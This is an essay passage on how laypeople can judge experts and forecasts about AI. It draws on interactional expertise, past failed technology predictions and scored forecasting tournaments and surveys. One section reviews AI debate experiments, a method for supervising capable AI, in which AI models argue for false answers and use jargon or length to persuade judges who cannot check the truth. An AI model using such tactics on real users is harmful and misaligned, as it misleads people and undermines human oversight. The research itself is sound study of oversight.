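Patel is a kind of expert that Goldman's list does not cover well, one who knows a field by talking to the people in it. The sociologist Harry Collins calls this interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a subject as specialists do without being able to contribute to the research. Collins acquired it among physicists who look for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. He began interviewing them in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he attended nearly all their conferences for about a decade. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), he believes that peer reviewers and science journalists can also gain this kind of expertise.

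Collins describes two tests of it in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016). In the earlier test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field both answered. Nine other physicists read the anonymous answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two mistook him for the physicist.

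In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise with eight new questions and more people. He answered the questions himself, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists without special knowledge |
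|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins nearly as highly as their colleagues and well above the astronomers, even though the astronomers had attended seminars on the subject and at least one had reviewed papers for committees. Credentials from a neighboring field can therefore mislead a layperson. A distinguished statistician or neuroscientist, for example, may know little more about language models than a well-read journalist.

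The right-hand column matters more for laypeople. Markers without special knowledge gave everyone about the same score, and Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool because all experts look the same to them. There were only two such markers, so the exact figures mean little, but they give no evidence that an untrained listener can tell the difference. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) describes a related experiment in which people talked about color with color-blind and normally sighted speakers and could not tell them apart. Fluent talk can show a specialist that a speaker knows the field's current views, but not that the speaker can do the work or that the field is right about the future.

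Such knowledge also goes out of date. One of the 2015 questions asked which sources of noise a detector avoids by being underground. Collins was convinced that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He was thinking mainly of shifting air masses, which physicists had worried about a decade earlier, before they decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. A decade is a long time in AI, where the transformer is less than ten years old.

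Collins had lost some of his sense of whom to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility with other physicists. To an outsider, the paper looked as if it could win a Nobel Prize. People outside AI who come across an impressive paper on the limits of language models likewise can't tell from the paper alone whether researchers take it seriously.

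### Can a novice recognize an expert at all?

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that people who need moral advice cannot use it, because recognizing good advice takes moral expertise, and anyone with that expertise does not need the advice. Nguyen extends the worry to all "cognitive islands", his term for fields in which only experts can identify other experts. A field is an island if it has no test whose result outsiders can read and no links to other fields that have one. Axe-throwing is not an island, since anyone can see whether the axe hits the target. Particle physics is not one either, even though outsiders cannot judge its papers, because nuclear engineers rely on it and everyone can see that reactors work.

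In subjects where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, a person with poor judgment picks poor advisers, who make that judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. People with different starting views will also choose different experts, so they cannot settle a dispute by agreeing on whom to ask.

Nguyen rejects Cholbi's conclusion that expert advice on an island is useless, because few people are complete novices. People with a little knowledge may notice that an adviser keeps raising arguments that they had missed and, on reflection, find better than their own. That is a reason to think the adviser knows more than they do. The method works only if their sense of a good argument is roughly sound, and Nguyen admits that he has no safeguard for people whose judgment is seriously flawed.

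People outside the field can test claims about what AI can do today, so these claims are not on what Nguyen calls an island. Anyone can give a chatbot a task, and when a model refuted Erdős's conjecture, mathematicians could check the proof without trusting OpenAI. Forecasts are harder to judge because they can't be tested until the predicted date. A claim that AI will never do something has no such date, so it may remain unsettled indefinitely. Nguyen calls fields that are this hard to test "cognitive swamps". His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, where the tests were so obscure that for a while the field worked much like an island.

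Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria can help people who already trust the wrong sources. He agrees that people use the criteria, but thinks they can only extend trust that people already have. Suppose a man trusts commentators who consider language models a fad. They will tell him which credentials count, which experts are paid by a company and why the majority are just following one another. He can then apply all five criteria conscientiously and still believe the commentators. Levy notes that climate contrarians do much the same when they dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink.

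This is a strong objection to four of the criteria. It is weaker against track records, because the man can see for himself when the commentators he trusts get a clear prediction wrong. For example, they may have written that no AI would win a certain contest by a certain date, and then one does. If the prediction was vague, they may still persuade him that they were right, which is another reason to prefer forecasters who name a specific feat.

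### Experiments with opposed debaters

Researchers have tested how well non-experts judge an argument between two better-informed parties, mostly to learn how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth.

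In an influential early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), debaters argued about a text that they could read and the judge could not. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Later work found that when nobody has a hidden text, debate does not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Disputes over AI's future are of this second type, since neither Chollet nor Patel has a text that contains the answer.

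*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test without a hidden text. The 507 participants judged statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the main condition, participants read a debate in which one copy of an AI model defended a true statement and another copy defended a false one, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

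Hearing both sides therefore seems better than hearing one, though the debate group also began with more errors to correct. A score of 57.6% is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The judges had some sense of when they were right. When they gave an answer after a debate and rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were correct 75% of the time, but these answers made up only 28% of the total. Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of small groups, giving more weight to confident judges, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Participants gained nothing further from discussing the question with each other after the debate, which fits Goldman's point that opinions are worth most when people form them separately.

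People who start out wrong may gain less from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the judges assessed factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already had firm views. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among skeptics, which is roughly what Levy would expect.

Judges also respond to things unrelated to truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts on detective stories 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not it was right. People with little confidence in their own answers may be especially easy to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded such people equally well of truths and falsehoods.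 People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead, but 45% of the initial answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the answers. A judge of a detective story can look for the clue that rules out a suspect, and a debater discussing supersonic airliners can cite Concorde. No comparable fact can settle what AI will be unable to do in 2030. To test judgments about the future, researchers would have to stage debates on open questions that will be answered by a set date, record the judges' probabilities, and score them once the answers are known.

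## How past forecasts about other technologies turned out

We can already check a forecast from 1903 against what happened. Collections of failed predictions often include the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who denied that people would fly, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who denied that they would get useful energy from atoms. Both men knew a great deal of physics, and engineers soon did what they had ruled out. But both men stated their views more carefully than the versions people repeat suggest.

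### Newcomb on flight

Newcomb's essay "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" appeared in a New York weekly on October 22, 1903 (the date given by Today in Science History), eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flights. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just failed to get a machine into the air, and Newcomb explained why he expected others to fail too.

Newcomb's main argument, reprinted in his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), is based on a scaling law. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. A machine small enough to fit in a watch case might carry a button around the room, but Newcomb doubted that a machine of any size could carry a man.

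The law is correct, but Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor can change the design instead of enlarging it. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law compared only machines built on the same model. He still considered it proved that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. In the magazine, however, he thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would discover natural forces that could carry them between continents faster than a bird. In the book he called this only "not impossible".

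The Wrights needed no new force to fly, only wood, cloth, wire and a small gasoline engine. Newcomb had pictured a flat plate ten feet square that would have to move at up to a few hundred feet per second, and he could not see how the pilot would stop without falling. The Wrights' curved wings had about five times that area and held the machine up at less than 50 feet per second. Their flights of December 1903 covered less than 900 feet, so they did not refute Newcomb's claim about long distances. But Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles in October 1905, so the claim was already false when the book came out. Newcomb had mistaken a sound law about one design for a limit on all designs.

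### Rutherford and Szilard on atomic energy

Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed atomic power in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on September 11, 1933. Experimenters were then breaking nuclei by firing protons at them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he reasoned that accelerating the protons took much more energy than the broken nuclei gave back, which was true for protons.

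Accounts differ on how far Ernest Rutherford ruled out atomic power in 1933. In one newspaper's version, he was talking only about the means and knowledge then available. *Nature* reported that he called the hope of power from atoms "the merest moonshine". In a 1939 biography, he adds that he believed people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The bluntest version appeared in New Zealand, where the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told readers that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. A statement that was true of 1933 thus reached laypeople as something close to a claim that atomic power would never be possible.

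The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he recalls crossing a street soon afterwards and realizing that an element might absorb one neutron, split, and give off two. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and in such an element each split would supply the neutrons for the next ones. Nobody would have to pay for them by running an accelerator. If both neutrons from every split went on to split another nucleus, the number of splits would double each round, and the 80th doubling would bring it to 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. (Szilard told the story on tape decades later, so the details of the street crossing rest on his memory.)

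Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. Colleagues were unimpressed, and Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 anyway, listing uranium and thorium as unstable elements. He later assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and a team in Chicago that included Szilard ran the first chain reaction in December 1942.

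A layperson in 1934 would have had little reason to believe Szilard over Rutherford. Rutherford had better credentials and years of experimental experience, other physicists shared his doubts, and Szilard was telling people to try the wrong element.

### Clarke's first law

Arthur C. Clarke discusses both denials in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). His first law, stated in the same book, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. Clarke traces bad denials to two causes. In a "failure of nerve", the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion they support. Clarke puts Newcomb here, which seems fair, since Newcomb's own essay contains Bell's way around the scaling law. In a "failure of imagination", the forecaster reasons well but the vital fact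 is still undiscovered. Rutherford belongs here because nobody in 1933 knew that uranium could split and release more neutrons.

Better reasoning could prevent the first kind of failure but not the second. When an expert denies something, neither the expert nor a layperson can usually tell whether an undiscovered fact will overturn the denial.

Isaac Asimov later added a corollary to Clarke's law, saying that when the lay public fervently supports an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Clarke had collected examples of scientists who were wrong about airplanes and rockets, while Asimov was thinking of enthusiasms such as astrology. Neither of them counted cases, so both rules rest on the examples they happened to remember.

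### Why famous failures prove little

Suppose that scientists declared 1,000 technologies impossible in the last century and were right about 950 of them. An author could still fill an entertaining book with the other 50. Its readers would learn that eminent people can be wrong, but not how often, because the book would look much the same if 950 of the claims had been wrong.

In a rarely quoted part of his essay, Newcomb rejected some inventors' proposal to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin, hollow shell. He called it futile because no known substance could withstand the pressure of the air outside, and 120 years later nobody has flown such a balloon. He also preferred airships to airplanes, because a larger airship gains lift as fast as it gains weight. That preference would have seemed fairly sound for a few years in the 1930s, since airships carried paying passengers across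 the Atlantic on a regular schedule before airplanes did.

People also forget optimistic forecasts that failed. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy, but by 1975 no one had. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, citing the failed prediction of underwater cities. But he adds that wireless telephones and computers did better than even some of their inventors expected.

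Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, complains that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is feasible consist of lists of past forecasts, prescient ones from authors who believe in forecasting and embarrassing ones from those who do not.

### Scoring whole collections of forecasts

A fairer method is to score every checkable forecast in a collection. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) does this for the 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, considered very likely by the end of the century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compares forecasts made by different methods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti,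 2018) checks forecasts from the 1990s of what armies would have by 2020. The research firm Arb Research scored forecasts in the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned that work, reports the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022).

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
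| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Eight judges rated it, on average, at least a good prediction that had come true | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, from many sources | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Army scientists judged that the technology existed, with partial credit | Average of 0.76 |
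| Arb Research | 389, at least 30 years ahead | Scorers called it right; unclear cases left out | Asimov 44%, Clarke 47%, Heinlein 32% |

The results range from 14% to 76% partly because the scoring rules differ. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, but failed if it happened in 1995. Kott and Perconti did not penalize early arrival. They counted a technology as existing if anyone in a developed country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally. They also removed caveats from the forecasts, so "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available".

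The success rate of a single book's forecasts can depend on the scoring rule. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the 30% rule to *The Year 2000* and found that 12 of the 32 forecasts she could verify had succeeded, or 37.5%. Albright's judges had counted 45% as successful. Some old forecasts are too vague to interpret with certainty. For example, a 1964 report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been around since 1942.

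*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a small 2025 pilot by Spicer, used language models to extract and score the predictions in one short newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions the models extracted matched ones that Arb had found, and the models and Arb gave the same score to seven of those ten. Disagreement on the other three suggests that a difference between hit rates of 44% and 47% is noise.

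These studies mostly score predictions that a technology would arrive by a certain date, but their results also apply to claims that it would not, since those claims would have been right whenever the predictions failed. Someone who had answered "not by 2000" to each of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations would have been right on about 55 of them. The same approach would have done badly on Kott and Perconti's military list, where most of the technologies did appear. Rejecting every prediction is therefore no substitute for knowing something about the technologies involved.

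None of these collections counts inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation, because failing to foresee a weapon can do as much harm as expecting one that never comes. The omission is even more serious for judging limits, because a forecaster in 1930 would have left an event like Szilard's chain reaction off the list, and readers cannot tell from a list of forecasts how many such events its author missed.

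### Experts, methods and horizons

The novelists Asimov and Clarke did about as well as the professional futurists Kahn and Wiener. This is only weak evidence that outsiders can match specialists, because the two pairs forecast different things and the novelists were not ordinary laypeople (Asimov had a doctorate in chemistry). The predictions also varied in difficulty. Of those that Arb's scorers considered hardest, Clarke got 14 of 24 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

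Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine". He has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, so he has some reason to want futurists to look respectable. But he published the data and chose the three writers without checking how they had done. Counting the unclear cases as misses lowers Asimov's success rate from 44% to 35%.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were best at predicting when. Experts predicted the largest number of events that eventually occurred, though often at the wrong time. If that holds generally, an expert's claim that something will be possible deserves more trust than a claim that it will happen in five years, and a claim that something can't happen by 2030 needs more support than an expert's intuition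 about pace. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, so a reader can't correct for the error by adding a few years.

The project behind that study later grew to 1,055 verified forecasts, which analysts selected from 2,279 in 300 documents. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion. But the researchers could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

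Mullins found a similar ranking for forecasts at least ten years ahead. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, and experts' forecasts 16%. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single document, the 1964 report with the rocket weapon. The quantitative ones came from three documents, whose success rates were 68%, 43% and 20%. One of these projected the growth of cities and towns, which is probably easier to predict than new weapons. The difference in success rates may be due as much to the documents and their subjects as to the methods.

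The evidence on whether accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead is also mixed. Fye and colleagues saw accuracy drop sharply beyond ten years, but Mullins found success rates of 34% at 10 years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. This is partly because the 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a 30-year forecast a window of 18, so a roughly constant success rate means the typical error in years grew. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions in 1999 for both 2009 and 2019, which allows a comparison within a single forecaster. By Karnofsky's account, about half of the 2009 predictions came true or nearly so, but among the 2019 predictions the false and nearly false ones outnumbered the rest by almost three to one.

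The collections agree more about which types of technology are easier to predict. Albright's judges accepted about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication and less than half of those in other fields. Kott and Perconti's average scores were 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found computers and robots easier to predict than other technologies, but could not explain why. Albright's guess is that computing was already becoming cheaper and more powerful at a steady rate in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extrapolate. There was no such trend for human hibernation, which was among the book's worst predictions.

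### Confidence and baselines

Kahn and Wiener's biggest mistake may have been overconfidence. They wrote that a responsible person could consider each of the 100 innovations very likely, and that they would probably agree about 90–95% of the time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, thinks they meant that nine in ten would happen, because they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations on which they would accept bets at odds of up to five to one, or a probability of about 83%. They must have given the innovations on the first list a higher probability than that.

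If the forecasters gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a better (lower) score of 0.25. The forecasters identified real possibilities but were far too confident about them.

After searching for systematic evidence, Muehlhauser concluded that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts. Two of his reasons are that most of them do not state a probability and that they lack a baseline. A hit rate of 45% would be impressive if informed people in 1967 had considered most of the list absurd, but poor if simply continuing trends would have reached 70%. He was not convinced by the random-guess baselines that Fye's group used, and wanted a comparison of several methods on the same questions.

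### Experts against a simple formula

Energy costs allow that comparison, because experts and formulas can forecast the same number. The best-known formula is Wright's law. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright (no relation to the brothers) reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general form,

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b),

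where C₀ is the cost when producers have made x₀ units in total, C(x) is the cost when they have made x, and b measures how fast costs fall. A 20% drop per doubling means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b ≈ 0.32.

Suppose that solar panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them, and that the cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. At 800 gigawatts, total production has doubled three times, so the predicted cost is 0.8³ = 0.512, or about 51 cents per watt. If each doubling takes three years, this takes nine years, and the cost falls by about 7% a year. A forecaster can calculate this without knowing what a solar cell is made of, but she has to estimate future production. If total production reaches 1,600 gigawatts instead, the predicted cost is about 41 cents.

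In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues tested such formulas in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They gathered experts' earlier estimates of the future costs of six energy technologies, each with a range of uncertainty. They then computed what statistical models would have predicted from the data available in various past years. Some models used Wright's law, and others assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage each year. They compared all the forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

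The models did better overall. Their middle estimates were closer to the real costs, and their ranges contained those costs much more often than the experts' did. The experts knew far more about how the technologies worked, but they were too sure of their estimates. Almost every forecast of either kind was too pessimistic about how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways that past data did not reflect.

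This is the best evidence here that knowing how a technology works adds little to a forecast of how fast it will improve, but it covers a narrow kind of question. Wright's law applies only to products that people already make and whose costs someone has recorded. In October 1903 nobody had built a working airplane, so forecasters had no cost trend to extend and had to weigh arguments like Newcomb's to judge whether people would fly. Forecasters who extend trends in AI face a similar gap between what they can measure, such as a test score, and the ability they want to predict.

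### An early comparison of experts and laypeople on AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared predictions about AI by experts and non-experts. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drew on 257 predictions published from 1950 onward, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that the 62 expert predictions looked much like the 33 from non-experts, and that both looked like older predictions that had already failed. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. The paper found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

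Many writers cited this as proof that expertise is useless for predicting AI. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Its "expert authority" column recorded how the person had arrived at the date, and exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model of progress could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could be counted as an expert. Both men acknowledged the error.

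The spreadsheet also contained duplicates. Most of its dates were still in the future, so the comparison could show whether two groups agreed but not which was more accurate. After AI Impacts cleaned the data and sorted people by occupation, it found that researchers who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, and that futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known something that their colleagues did not. But people who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose a career building it, so a layperson who asks only AGI researchers will hear early dates whether or not the evidence supports them.

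## How forecasts of AI by experts, trained forecasters and the public turned out

Armstrong and Sotala's data could not show who forecast AI best. Researchers have since gathered forecasts that state a probability and a deadline, and some can now be scored because their deadlines have passed.

### The tournament of 2022

The tournament that Matthews turned to, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 169 people for it. Some were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, usually on politics and economics. The others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had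 answers by mid-2025.

Four of the answers concerned what AI systems could do. Three were scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had given to what happened.

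| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835, both far worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The experts' score is only slightly better than the superforecasters', even though they thought the gold medal almost four times as likely.

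How strongly the table counts against the forecasters depends on how far the four outcomes had a common cause. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probability for all four together would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, which would be good reason to doubt their forecasts. But a single cause, faster progress in language models than people expected, could have produced all four. If the outcomes always occurred together, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and about 1 in 12. The appropriate figure for each group lies somewhere between its two estimates, and four correlated questions may provide little more evidence than one.

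The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters but did worse on two climate technologies. This counts against the explanation that they did better on AI because they knew more about it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both technologies.

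Experts and trained forecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. That score includes questions on other topics, such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen, so it does not show how much worse the public did on AI alone.

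Individual participants, expert or not, did not beat two rules that any layperson could apply, which were to predict no change or to predict that the current trend would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On the Olympiad question, though, "no change" would have been as wrong as a forecast can be. The medians of all participants' forecasts were better than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but they did not clearly beat the trend rule.

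The institute had also hoped to use accuracy on these questions to decide whose long-range views to trust. It found no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was this century. The next batch of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

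### What AI researchers said when asked for dates

AI Impacts, the group that found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

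*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance of this was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. When they asked about the full automation of labor instead, the median was more than 69 years later. Yet every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. The respondents seem to have had no settled date in mind, and to have worked one out from whichever question they got.

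The median year depends partly on the analysts' judgment. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve through those points, combine everyone's curves and read off the year at which the combined curve reaches 50%. They have to choose which type of curve to fit and how to combine the curves.

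Critics worry that the people who answer AI Impacts' survey are the ones most excited about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the 2023 response rate at 15%, compared with 4% for a larger rival survey, and describes efforts to keep people with unusual views from dominating. Enthusiasts may still be overrepresented, but that cannot explain the survey's largest known miss, in mathematics, where respondents were far too pessimistic.

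### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts, who are computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy researchers whom a government would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and part of the pay depends on accuracy. The questions have written rules for deciding the answer, which most earlier surveys lacked.

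On most questions, the public expected slower progress than the experts did. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. The median expert also expected that people would use generative AI to help with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

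Murphy and colleagues showed everyone the latest scores, so ignorance of them does not explain the gap. Carelessness does not seem to explain it either, because among members of the public, those who had forecast well in other studies and those who had forecast badly did not differ systematically in how much progress they expected. Forecasts also differed little among the kinds of expert, with computer scientists who study AI giving much the same numbers as economists.

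The later surveys show where the groups agree and disagree. In the following table, the forecasts of task length come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and those about drugs and electricity come from the panel (LEAP)'s *Wave 2* (2025).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success at the end of 2026, in hours of human work | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
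| Year in which that length reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Share of US electricity used for AI, 2030 | 7% | 6% | about the same as experts |

The groups tend to agree about the next year or two and disagree about later dates. In the first row, all three groups' forecasts were too low or soon will be. The evaluation group METR, which measures task length, put the best model at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had allowed eight months for a change that appeared in METR's data in less than three weeks.

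Experts also underestimated progress on a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast within weeks of the survey closing. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so the jump in ability was smaller than the jump in the score.

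### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by the summer of 2025, when the panel was asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them put the chance at about 30% or less and another quarter put it at 81% or more.

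OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems, came about a year later, in September 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann had conjectured in 1859 where a certain function equals zero, which is related to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

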